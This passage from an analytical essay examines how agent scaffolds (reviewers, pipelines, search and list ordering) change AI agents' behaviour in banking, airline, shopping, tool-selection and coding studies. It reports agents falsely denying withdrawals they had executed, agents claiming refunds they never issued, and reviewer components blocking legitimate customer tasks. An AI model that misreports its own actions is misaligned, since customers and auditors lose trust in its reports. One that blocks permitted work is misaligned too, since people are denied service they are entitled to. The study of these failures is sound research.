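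Customer service is a closer comparison than olympiad maths. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) placed a reviewer between an airline's agent and its booking tools, using the same model for both roles. With GPT-5.4, adding the reviewer raised the share of tasks calling for a refusal that the agent handled correctly in all four attempts from 75% to 92%. But the number of legitimate tasks it completed in all four attempts fell from 5 to 2 of 26. That number also fell in retail, from 62 to 55 of 107, and in telecoms, from 14 to 11 of 26. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such drop on the legitimate airline tasks.

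The reviewer's results also depended on what information it received. When Kang and colleagues added a checklist of what each action requires, GPT-5.4's losses disappeared. When they hid the conversation, none of 104 legitimate runs succeeded, because the reviewer could not see whether the customer had agreed to the booking. Coded checks are limited for the same reason. Kang and colleagues count 29 of the airline's 43 requirements as depending on the conversation or on earlier lookups, and coded guards that received only the proposed action cut Sonnet's legitimate completions from 50% to 19%.

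A reviewer can do even more damage if it may replace a decision instead of only blocking it. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) had two small models review proposals that were already the best of seven options. Each model replaced 85 of 96 with a worse option. When a replacement took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke a rule, all 96 remained unchanged. In a later test, Ali gave the reviewers an explicit option to keep the proposal. One model kept all 48 correct proposals and the other replaced all 48.

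Huyut also cites Ahn and Kim's *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) as evidence of excessive blocking. In their test of an investment assistant, an add-on filter cut useful answers from 120 to 88. This is weak evidence, because 28 of the 32 blocked runs used questions written to provoke a violation and only 4 used ordinary ones.

One possible reason wrongful refusals did not rise at the bank is that models tend to agree with themselves. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), models that reviewed their own right answers kept 467 of 468 in maths and 449 of 493 on knowledge questions. A reviewer like that would rarely block a correct action, but it would also tend to approve a miscounted day. Tanveer's result points the other way on similar material, so an integrator can't assume that a same-model reviewer will be lenient. Huyut's reviewer also had the full conversation, and it could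 block actions but not replace them.

### Actions that the agent denied taking

The agent may already have processed the withdrawal by the time a customer who missed the deadline asks for an exception. Typically, it then replies that the period has expired and that it can't process the withdrawal. Huyut found that in 26% of the 287 runs with a violation, the agent falsely told the customer that it had not taken an action.

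To find these denials, Huyut had two language models compare the messages with the executed actions. The 26% counts only runs that both models flagged, and the less strict model flagged 41%. Huyut then coded 100 runs without seeing the models' labels. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

The analysis was exploratory, and the percentage could easily be too high. The scripted message presupposes a refusal, so it may have led the agent to talk as if it had refused. A real customer who had just heard that the withdrawal had gone through would have no reason to ask for an exception.

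Denials were most common in the pipeline, at 41% of violations. There, the model fills in a single form, listing its actions before writing its message. In several runs, the model corrected its date calculation partway through the message, but the withdrawal was already on the list and the software executed it. The order of the two fields may therefore have determined what happened to some customers' loans. Asking for the calculation before the list might have prevented some of these errors, though Huyut didn't test this.

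Contact centres often check quality by reading a sample of conversations. Someone reading one of these conversations would see a polite and correct refusal. The customer would also believe the refusal, and might not learn that the loan had been cancelled until the bank asked for its money back.

An auditor can't rely on the final records alone either. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries. Of the runs that reached the right result, 80% had failed at least one required step (the grading is strict, since one failed item fails the whole process check). *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such results "corrupt successes". For example, two agents may file identical bank disputes when only one has told the customer that the bank also needs written confirmation. An auditor who looked only at the filed dispute would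 miss the omission.

Conversations can also mislead in the opposite direction. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs and found that in 36% the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund. Language models were poor at spotting these false claims, even with a full description of the task, because they tended to judge a run successful when it ended with a confident message. An automated audit would probably work better if it checked each claim against the log instead of asking a model whether the task was completed. Huyut found almost no false claims of this kind, perhaps because the bank's tools always work.

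### Is the harness the model?

Huyut's title suggests that the scaffold matters as much as the model. The results for two of the four models come close to supporting this.

| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 82.1% (policy search) | 93.6% (reviewer) | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.6% (tool loop) | 92.9% (reviewer) | 8.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.7% (policy search) | 93.6% (pipeline) | 3.8 |
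| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.8% (policy search, customer history) | 89.7% (reviewer) | 1.9 |

Under any one scaffold, the best and worst models differed by at most 7.7 points. Changing the scaffold shifted the scores of Qwen and the older DeepSeek model by more than that. Qwen ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last with policy search. If a bank approved Qwen in the pipeline, where it scored 91.7%, and later moved the manual behind a search tool, its agent would be clearly worse than the one it had approved.

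The smaller spreads between scaffolds are weak evidence of a real difference. With 156 cases and about 90% correct, each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 156}$, or 2.4 points. Five independent scores with that much noise would typically differ by 5 or 6 points from best to worst even if the scaffolds were equally good. The real scores differ less by chance because every scaffold faced the same cases. Tests that account for this find evidence of a scaffold effect for Qwen (p < 0.001) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (p = 0.003), but not for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (p = 0.92).

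Huyut's subtitle adds that the effect is uneven across models, which is a claim about the interaction between model and scaffold. The test for that interaction gave p = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and Huyut accepts that the evidence is only suggestive. But the advice to validate the model and scaffold together doesn't depend on that test. If even one model in four is as sensitive as Qwen, a bank can't know whether its own model is too until it tests that model with its scaffold.

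Some of the p-values are probably too small, because the pooled tests treat every pairing of a model and a case as a separate observation. The 156 cases are variations on 39 situations, each written in two wordings and with or without an impatient customer. Most of the differences come from a few rules, since accuracy on seven of the eleven groups of rules was at least 93% in every setup except policy search.

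The study has a single author, relied on one invented manual and involved no real customers, although Huyut published the code and every run for others to check. The models ran with reasoning mode off. A stronger model that worked through the dates before acting would probably count the days correctly, which would remove many of the failures and could change which scaffold performs best.

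## Shopping agents and tool lists: how the options shown affect the choice

A search component determines which products a shopping agent reads about, much as the bank's search component determined which rules the model read. Suppose a person asks for a good desk lamp. The scaffold sends a query to a shop, the shop returns a list, and the model picks a lamp from it. Before the model picks, the ranking software has already determined which lamps are on the list, their order, and the details and labels shown with them.

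The shop usually ranks the products, but the integrator can also change what the model sees, because the scaffold can re-sort the list, shorten it or remove labels. The same issue arises with tools. If five weather services could answer a question, some component has to list them in some order.

### A mock shop with shuffled products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to measure these effects. The agent received a screenshot of eight real products in two rows of four and had to put one in the cart. The researchers kept the request deliberately vague, asking for a good product for a typical person. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types, from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomly altered prices, ratings and review counts, attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random,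 and shuffled the products so that position carried no information about quality.

They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model. Each product $j$ gets a score $U_j$, which adds up contributions from its position, labels, price, rating, reviews and the product itself. The probability that the agent picks it is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

Adding $\beta$ to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by $e^\beta$. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row rather than the bottom row added 1.224 to the score, which multiplied the odds by 3.4.

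The position columns below show the share of sales that the estimates imply for each of eight identical products, which would each get 12.5% if position made no difference. The label columns show how the share changes for a product that starts at 10%.

| Model | Best position | Worst position | With "Overall Pick" | With "Sponsored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% (top, 2nd column) | 3% (bottom, 1st) | 24.3% | 8.9% |
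| GPT-4.1 | 37% (top, 1st) | 4% (bottom, 3rd) | 19.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% (top, 3rd) | 6% (bottom, 2nd) | 42.6% | 7.9% |

All three models picked products in the top row more often, but the best column differed between models, so a shop can't know which spot is most valuable without knowing which model is shopping. Allouah and colleagues estimate that with Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top would offset more than a doubling of its price, compared with a 17% increase for Gemini. The doubling is an extrapolation, since most of the random price changes were far smaller.

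Position still affected the models' choices when they received a plain text list, so the effect doesn't come only from reading screenshots. The "Overall Pick" label had an even larger effect in this format, raising a 10% share to between 56% and 73%.

Ranking affects the choice less when customers say what they care about. Telling the models to ignore position helped little, but adding that the user was price-sensitive did more. In the text list, it nearly eliminated GPT-4.1's bias towards the first product and reduced Claude's by about 40%. It also sharply reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" label.

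### The same two lamps, 10,000 times

Suppose a shop's text list contains two equally good lamps at $40, with lamp A first and lamp B second, and 10,000 customers send agents that run on Claude Sonnet 4. In the text-list experiment, first place added 2.010 to a product's score and second place added 1.370. Everything else cancels because the lamps are equally good, so

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.010 - 1.370)}} \approx 0.655$$

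Lamp A sells about 6,550 units and lamp B about 3,450. If the shop swaps their positions, the sales figures swap too, so the order alone determines which lamp gets about 3,100 sales, or 31% of the total, worth $124,000. The same calculation gives about 4,400 sales for GPT-4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it gives about 700, which is too small to distinguish from zero in that experiment.

No customer receives a worse lamp, so none has a reason to complain. The maker of lamp B loses about 1,550 sales compared with an even split, but can't detect this from any single purchase. Someone would have to compare sales with the lamps listed in both orders to detect the loss.

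The example applies estimates from lists of eight to a list of two. This relies on the logit model's assumption that the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen doesn't depend on what else is listed, but real choices may not work that way. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested pairs directly in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, using headphones and coffee machines. GPT-4o picked the first product in about 65% of trials where the marketing text had little effect. This result matches the lamp example partly by luck, since those trials include price gaps of up to 26%.

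When the two products were identical, including in price, every model in the main data picked the first one nearly every time. For the models that responded strongly to price, being listed first offset a price difference of at most 3.2%, or about $4 on a $130 pair of headphones, so a small discount on the second product could change the choice. The offset was 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for two models that barely reacted to price.

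Order therefore works mainly as a tie-breaker for a price-sensitive model when the products differ only in price. Allouah and colleagues probably found much larger price equivalents because their products differed in several ways at once, so a higher price was less decisive.

### The first offer to arrive

Options can also come one after another. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, messaged the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The customers' agents accepted the first offer in 60 to 100% of cases and rarely the third. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, which took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

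The experiment scored agents on whether the order met the customer's needs and on the price. It had no penalty for delay, which could have made it sensible to take the first acceptable offer. Some agents still paid without waiting for a second offer to compare.

The scaffold contributes to the reward for speed, because it determines when offers reach the model and whether the model can pay before the rest arrive. An integrator could hold all offers until a deadline and show them together. This would remove the reward, although the order of the list might then matter. Bansal and colleagues didn't test such a delay, but they found that the order of search results had little effect on what GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose. The small model Qwen3-4B, however, picked the third-listed restaurant 57% of the time.

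The length of the list also mattered. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit (the value of suitable orders minus the prices paid) fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they could see. A shorter list helps only if the search puts the right businesses on it. When the researchers supplied the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

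### Five tools that do the same job

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, looked at tools. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable web services, for jobs such as weather forecasting, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Each request ran five times with the list rotated, so that every service came first once. If $P_i$ is the share of calls that went to option $i$, their measure of bias is

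$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i - \tfrac{1}{5}\right|$$

This is the share of calls that would have to move to make the split even. By position in the list, it ranged across the seven models from 0.168 for Qwen3 235B to 0.504 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek's split is as uneven as one where the first of five tools gets 70% of the calls and the other four get 7 or 8% each. By service, the range was 0.25 to 0.37.

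In some groups, a model kept choosing the same service wherever it appeared in the list. Position tended to matter more in groups where no service dominated. Shuffling the list evens out the position effect over many calls, but it doesn't remove a model's preference for a particular service.

Blankenstein and colleagues therefore proposed taking the final choice away from the main model. A smaller model first removes the tools that can't do the job, and the scaffold then picks one of the remaining tools at random. The filter almost never kept an unsuitable tool, but it dropped 11% of the suitable ones. A dropped tool gets no calls at all, which is worse for its provider than last place. A random pick also ignores differences in speed or cost between suitable tools, so someone still has to decide whether an even split between providers is worth more than the fastest answer.

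### Newer models

Studies from 2026 suggest that order still matters a great deal when options are equally good. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano two identical tool listings, and they chose the first roughly 86% of the time and the second 14%. In an exploratory test with neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first only 21% of the time. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found that the five models they tested often picked the first tool when only the names differed.

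Listing order had little effect when the options differed clearly. When a request asked to copy in a second recipient and only one email tool had a field for this, all five models that Li and colleagues tested chose that tool, even when it was listed second. Wang found that order made no difference to GPT-5.4 nano's choices when only one of the tools covered the region or language in the request.

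In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels that differed in price, stars and reviews. Five small open models took the first hotel 88 to 100% of the time, whatever it was. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to differences between the hotels, though some still favoured one position. For instance, several Qwen3 models picked the first hotel only about 20% of the time.

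None of these studies repeats an earlier experiment on the successors of the same models, so they can't show exactly how much the effect has changed. Allouah and colleagues came closest when they reran their shop experiment after Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version. The preview chose products in the bottom row very slightly more often, while the final version clearly favoured the top row. Several products also gained or lost around 25 percentage points of market share, though nothing in the shop had changed.

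Newer models seem better at acting on real differences between options, but there is little sign that they ignore order when the options don't differ. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Wang's main results come from two small models, and Li and colleagues turned reasoning off or down to a minimum. A model that reasons first might find more differences between options, but if two options are identical, it still has to choose between them arbitrarily.

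### Is this just a flaw in the model?

One could object that the model's bias is responsible for all of this, not the ranking. If order didn't affect the model's choices, moving lamp A to the top would not make the model more likely to pick it.

For order, the objection is half right. Let $p$ be the probability that the model picks the first of two equally good products, and $q$ the share of lists in which the ranking puts A first. A's share of sales is then

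$$qp + (1-q)(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A has no advantage if the model is indifferent to order ($p = \tfrac{1}{2}$). A also has none if $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, however biased the model is, because A and B come first equally often. The advantage is a product of these two terms, an interaction effect in the sense used earlier, so it can't sensibly be divided into a share due to the model and a share due to the ranking. Whether A gains or loses also depends on which model is paired with which ranking. With Wang's figures, a list that always puts A first would give A about 86% of the choices with GPT-5.4 mini and 21% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

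An integrator can't retrain the model but can easily shuffle the list, which sets $q$ in the formula to one half. Shuffling discards any useful information that the ranking contains and the listings lack, such as how often customers return a lamp, so it makes most sense among options that are nearly tied.

When a scaffold filters a list by rank, the ranking affects the choice even if the model has no order bias. If a shop stocks 300 lamps and the scaffold passes on only the top ten, the other 290 are excluded before the model reads anything, so it can't buy them.

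Labels can affect an agent's choice even when the model has no flaw. A shop may well know which lamps customers keep, so it is reasonable for an agent to give some weight to "Overall Pick". The customer is then relying on how the shop awards the label, and the model cannot tell from the list whether the shop gives it to the lamp with the highest profit margin.

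## How much of an agent's behaviour depends on the scaffold

A scaffold that raises one model's score may lower another's. Similarly, in a shopping task, first place on a list helped a product with one model and hurt it with another. A single comparison therefore can't show how much an agent's behaviour depends on the scaffold, so researchers run several models under several scaffolds, repeat each pairing, and separate the variation in scores by source.

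### Splitting the variation into four parts

Wang and colleagues, whose *MedicalHarness* supplied the earlier definition of a scaffold, write the average score of model $m$ under scaffold $h$ on run $\sigma$ as

$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average across scaffolds minus $\mu$, and the scaffold effect $\beta_h$ is the scaffold's average across models minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the average score for a pairing of model and scaffold minus the sum of those three terms. The last term is a single run's score minus the average for its pairing. If every model runs equally often under every scaffold, the squares of the four terms other than $\mu$, summed over all runs, add up exactly to the total variation, so each term accounts for a share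 of it.

Suppose models A and B run under two scaffolds, and repeated runs always give the same score.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Both scaffolds average 70, so the scaffold effect is zero. Model A averages 75 and model B averages 65, each 5 points from 70, so the difference between models contributes $4 \times 5^2 = 100$ to the variation. Without an interaction, each model would score its own average under both scaffolds. Each of the four scores differs from its model's average by 5 points, so the interaction contributes another 100, or half of the total.

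The choice of scaffold changes each model's score by 10 points, in opposite directions, and determines whether A beats B by 20 points or ties with it. Someone who looked only at the scaffold's share would miss this and conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

Zhang and colleagues, in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use two simpler measures. Harness variance, HV, is the variance of one model's scores across scaffolds. Model variance, MV, is the variance of different models' scores under one scaffold. In the example, HV is 25 for each model, while MV is 100 under scaffold 1 and 0 under scaffold 2, for an average of 50. Wang and colleagues prove that both averages contain the interaction:

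$$\overline{HV} = V_{\text{scaffold}} + V_{\text{interaction}}, \qquad \overline{MV} = V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{interaction}}$$

Each $V$ is a sum of squares divided by the number of scores, so the average HV of 25 in the example comes entirely from interaction. HV also exceeds MV only when the scaffold's own effect exceeds the model's, so comparing HV with MV can miss a large interaction.

### The case that the scaffold matters more

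Zhang and colleagues claim that HV is often at least about as large as MV, and may be far larger in many current agent evaluations. They limit the claim to leading models of similar ability on long tasks that require many steps of tool use and recovery from errors. If they are right, model rankings on a leaderboard that doesn't list each model's scaffold may reflect differences between the scaffolds rather than the models.

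They say a controlled experiment in which MV was larger would falsify the claim. But the claim's "often" and "may" allow exceptions, so one such experiment could hardly refute it. Their conclusion drops these hedges and calls the scaffold "the binding constraint" on long tasks.

Their theoretical argument is that a model can correct a failed command only once the scaffold reports the failure. They propose measuring, among other things, how many steps pass between the scaffold detecting an error and the model receiving the correction. The argument gives good reason to expect scaffolds to matter on long tasks, but they took none of these measurements in their own experiment.

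Most of the evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing faults in real software, six leading models differed by only 4.9 points under a common scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code. On a smaller software test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under one scaffold and 34% under another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

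These gaps are large, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that public scaffolds differ in many ways at once and come from teams with different budgets. The comparisons may also be unrepresentative. The six models are close together partly because they are the top six, and people are more likely to publicise a large scaffold gap than a small one.

The gains from adding a search tool called WarpGrep show almost no interaction between tool and model, though the paper that reports them presents them as a visible interaction. The tool raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points, so it helped every model it was added to by almost the same amount. It also reversed the order of two models, which could happen only if the two were nearly tied or if just one of them got the tool.

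### Three models that score alike

Their own experiment is better evidence. They ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another software test, under three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one summarised the history, offered fewer tools, explained errors and retried. The full one also checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

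| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Every model gained 8.5 to 13 points when moved from the minimal to the full scaffold, while models under the same scaffold differed by at most 5 points. Average HV is 7.8 times average MV. The scaffold accounts for 87% of the variation in these scores, the interaction between scaffold and model for 9%, the model for 3%, and repeated runs for 1%.

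In the logs, agents under the minimal scaffold often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps, lost track of their history or broke something else. The full scaffold appears to have helped by catching failed edits and useless test commands before the agent submitted its work.

The gain from the fuller scaffolds is fairly convincing because it appears in all three models. The evidence that scaffolds change the models' ranking is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one extra solved task in 200 attempts. With only 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points from the choice of tasks alone, so the ranking could easily change with a different set of 100 tasks.

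The ratio of 7.8 also depends heavily on the choice of models and scaffolds. The three models were within a point of each other on a coding leaderboard, while the scaffolds ranged from bare to elaborate. If Kimi had scored 10 points lower under every scaffold, HV would be unchanged and the ratio would fall from 7.8 to about 0.6. The choice of models fits the claim's stated scope, but it means the 87% is of little use to a buyer choosing between a strong model and a cheap one.

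Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of models. They ran five open-weight models under each of five scaffolds that people already use, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. Each pairing attempted 107 medical tasks three times, for 8,025 runs in total.

| Kind of task | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Searching long patient records | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
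| Clinical data workflows | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Browser work | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The model matters most here on average, and its effect (MV) is larger than the scaffold's (HV) for every kind of task. But on patient records, the ratio of HV to MV rises from 0.64 to 1.45 when two models are left out and only the three in the paper's main comparison are counted. The scaffold then looks more important than the model.

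This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, since the five models are not leading ones of similar ability, but it makes any general figure for the scaffold's share look doubtful. The interaction also matters in practice, because no scaffold was best for every model and task. Most of the leads were small, and the best scaffold was clearly ahead of the second in only 2 of 20 pairings of a model with a kind of task.

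### Half a percent, and a gap of 35.6 points

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in safety scores, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The study covers six models and 60,112 scored answers. Its four benchmarks test whether a model avoids stereotypes, gives true answers, resists agreeing with the user's opinion, and refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

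Each model answered the questions directly and under three scaffolds. ReAct let the model reason in steps and call simple tools. The critic scaffold had a second copy of the model review the answer. Map-reduce split the question into parts, gave them to separate copies of the model and combined their answers. Overall, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce.

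A loss of 7.3 points under map-reduce is compatible with a 0.5% share of the variance because Gringras splits up the variance across individual answers, each of which is either safe or unsafe. About 74% of answers are safe, so this variance is roughly $0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.19$. The variance of the four overall rates is only about 0.0009, or 0.5% of the total. Much of the rest comes from differences between questions.

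Zhang and colleagues' 87% is a share of the variation between averaged scores, and averaging removes the differences between tasks. On Gringras's measure, Zhang and colleagues' scaffolds explain only about 0.7%, so the two headline figures are much closer than they look.

The variation in Gringras's rates can also be divided using the same four-part split that the other studies use. Gemini 3 Pro has to be left out because it has no data for one benchmark. The table shows approximate shares of the variation between averaged scores.

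| Study | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, software repair | 3% | 87% | 9% | 1% |
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Gringras, safety questions | 53% | 29% | 18% | not separated |

Calculated this way, average HV is about 20 in Gringras's data and 18.5 in Zhang and colleagues', so the scaffolds changed scores by similar amounts. Average MV is about 30 in Gringras's data and 2.4 in Zhang and colleagues'. Most of the gap between 29% and 87% comes from how much the models differed.

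Averaging over models also hides large differences between them. On the benchmark for agreeing with users, map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.4 points, but on the same questions Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, a difference of 35.6. The worked example showed a similar pattern. A company using either model would expect almost no change if it relied on the average.

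### Missing options, long tasks and unfinished answers

Map-reduce lowered scores partly because of how it divided the questions. Most were multiple choice, but the workers rarely received the options. In a sample of 150 questions, markers for the options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the step that divided the task, and in at most 5 of the inputs to any one worker. The copy of the model that wrote the final answer received the full question again, but it worked from the workers' answers to a different, open-ended task.

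Gringras then gave the options to every worker on 200 questions about stereotypes and truth. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Dropping the options therefore explains much of the loss for most models, but not all of it. (Gringras also used Opus to build much of the test software. Without Opus's results, the overall loss is 5.6 points.)

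The tasks were also short, and a scaffold has little chance to lose track of the history or recover from an error when the task is to answer one question. In about three-quarters of the ReAct runs with detailed records, the model called no tools, so the scaffold did little beyond changing the instructions.

Wang and colleagues' tests of single components show how much the length of a task can matter. They built a simple scaffold with a tight limit on the context, then turned off its summaries of older history. On browser tasks, where the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B typically took about 100 turns, its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. Without summaries, the history exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 runs. On clinical calculations, where the model took about 10 turns, turning off the summaries made almost no difference, though its score of 0.10 out of 1 was already too low to fall much.

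Task length only partly explains how much the scaffold matters. In the main experiment, the scaffold and its interaction together account for 40% of the variation on patient records but only 19% on browser work, even though browser work takes many more turns. Browser work also separates the models much more sharply, since some almost never succeeded at it.

The studies also define success differently. Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds often differed more in whether a run produced an answer than in how good the answer was. On clinical calculations, Qwen gave an answer in 46% of runs under one scaffold and in all of them under another. On the questions it answered under every scaffold, its average score varied only from 0.10 to 0.16. Of 96 such runs under the ZeroClaw scaffold, 50 hit the one-hour time limit.

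A small change to the scaffold can fix some missing answers. When ZeroClaw reminded Qwen to file a missing answer, Qwen's score on patient records rose from 0.42 to 0.51. The same change would help little in Gringras's data, where only about 1% of the responses were empty. Safety scores on short questions depend mostly on which answer the agent gives, while scores on long tasks also depend on whether it finishes.

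### GPT-6.2 Astra at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this was only with a special setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

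ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in its report on the previous model. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long histories. Keeping the reasoning is roughly the reverse of the caching bug in Claude Code, which discarded old reasoning.

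The scaffold's effect on GPT-6 Astra's score depended strongly on the effort setting. On the standard scaffold, the model scored from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. On the adapted scaffold, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including no reasoning effort. This range is narrow partly because scores can't exceed 100%. At high effort, the adapted scaffold cost about $19,000, compared with $41,000 for the standard one.

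OpenAI had already objected to the standard setup in the summer, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the low score to the scaffold discarding the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that commercial developers fit their scaffolds to each model, whereas the benchmark's scaffold is deliberately generic. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

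Customers will mostly use scaffolds that keep the reasoning, so the adapted score is a better guide to the performance they will get. Testing every model with the same scaffold removes one difference between companies, but that scaffold still suits some models better than others.

The setup appears to affect which model ranks first. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. ARC Prize's *Results* puts GPT-6.2 ahead, at 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.72%, but doesn't label the setups.

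Better models can also largely make up for a poor scaffold. Without retained reasoning, OpenAI's models rose from 7.8% in July to 70.3% in November, a bigger gain than the 30 points the adapted setup added for GPT-6.2. This counts against Zhang and colleagues' statement that no model upgrade can compensate for missing feedback in the scaffold, but it doesn't contradict their main claim, which is about models of similar ability.

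### Why success rates don't measure values

These figures all measure how often agents succeed or give the approved answer. An agent that fails to repair a program or loses a game hasn't favoured one person's interests over another's. A scaffold could therefore account for 87% of the variation in such scores without deciding any question on which people disagree.

Conversely, HV can be zero even when the scaffold changes what the agent does. Suppose the refund shop tests two scaffolds on 100 requests, and each gets 90 right. Under the first, the agent wrongly refuses refunds to ten customers with faulty headphones. Under the second, it gives refunds to ten customers with no valid claim. The scores are identical, so HV is zero, but the first scaffold's mistakes cost customers money and the second's cost the shop money.

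Gringras's benchmarks come closer to measuring values, but their scores also depend on how the question is asked. In a smaller experiment, Opus resisted the user's opinion in 42.1% of multiple-choice answers and 75.0% of open-ended ones. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones, so part of the gap may come from the grading. When Opus scores lower under map-reduce, it may have become more deferential, or it may just be reacting to the task's different wording.

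The critic scaffold gives a better example of a change in values. On the stereotype benchmark, the agent reads a passage about two people and has to say which of them did something, or that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Agents with the critic more often said the answer wasn't there. Their accuracy rose slightly when it was missing, from 96.8% to 98.6%, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when it was present.

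Someone who thinks a false accusation is much worse than a missed one might accept that exchange, but others might not. The overall safety score barely reflects the change, since it fell by only 0.8 points with the critic. The wording of the reviewer's instructions probably contributed to the change. In a further experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same but told the reviewer to look harder for bias, and accuracy on the benchmark fell for all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points.

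Researchers could apply the four-part split to choices of this kind by recording, for example, how often an agent grants late refunds instead of how often it decides correctly. They would need cases where competent people disagree about the right outcome, which benchmark designers usually try to remove. In *MedicalHarness*, an expert reviewed every task to make sure it was unambiguous. That makes the grading reliable but removes most of the cases where a scaffold could affect a disputed choice.

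## How to tell when a component makes a value-laden decision

Success rates don't show which components are normatively active, meaning that their design settles outcomes people could reasonably dispute. Four criteria help to identify such a component:

- Substitution: swapping only this component changes the outcome.
- Contestability: people could reasonably dispute which outcome is better.
- Finality: nothing later in the process notices the choice or reverses it.
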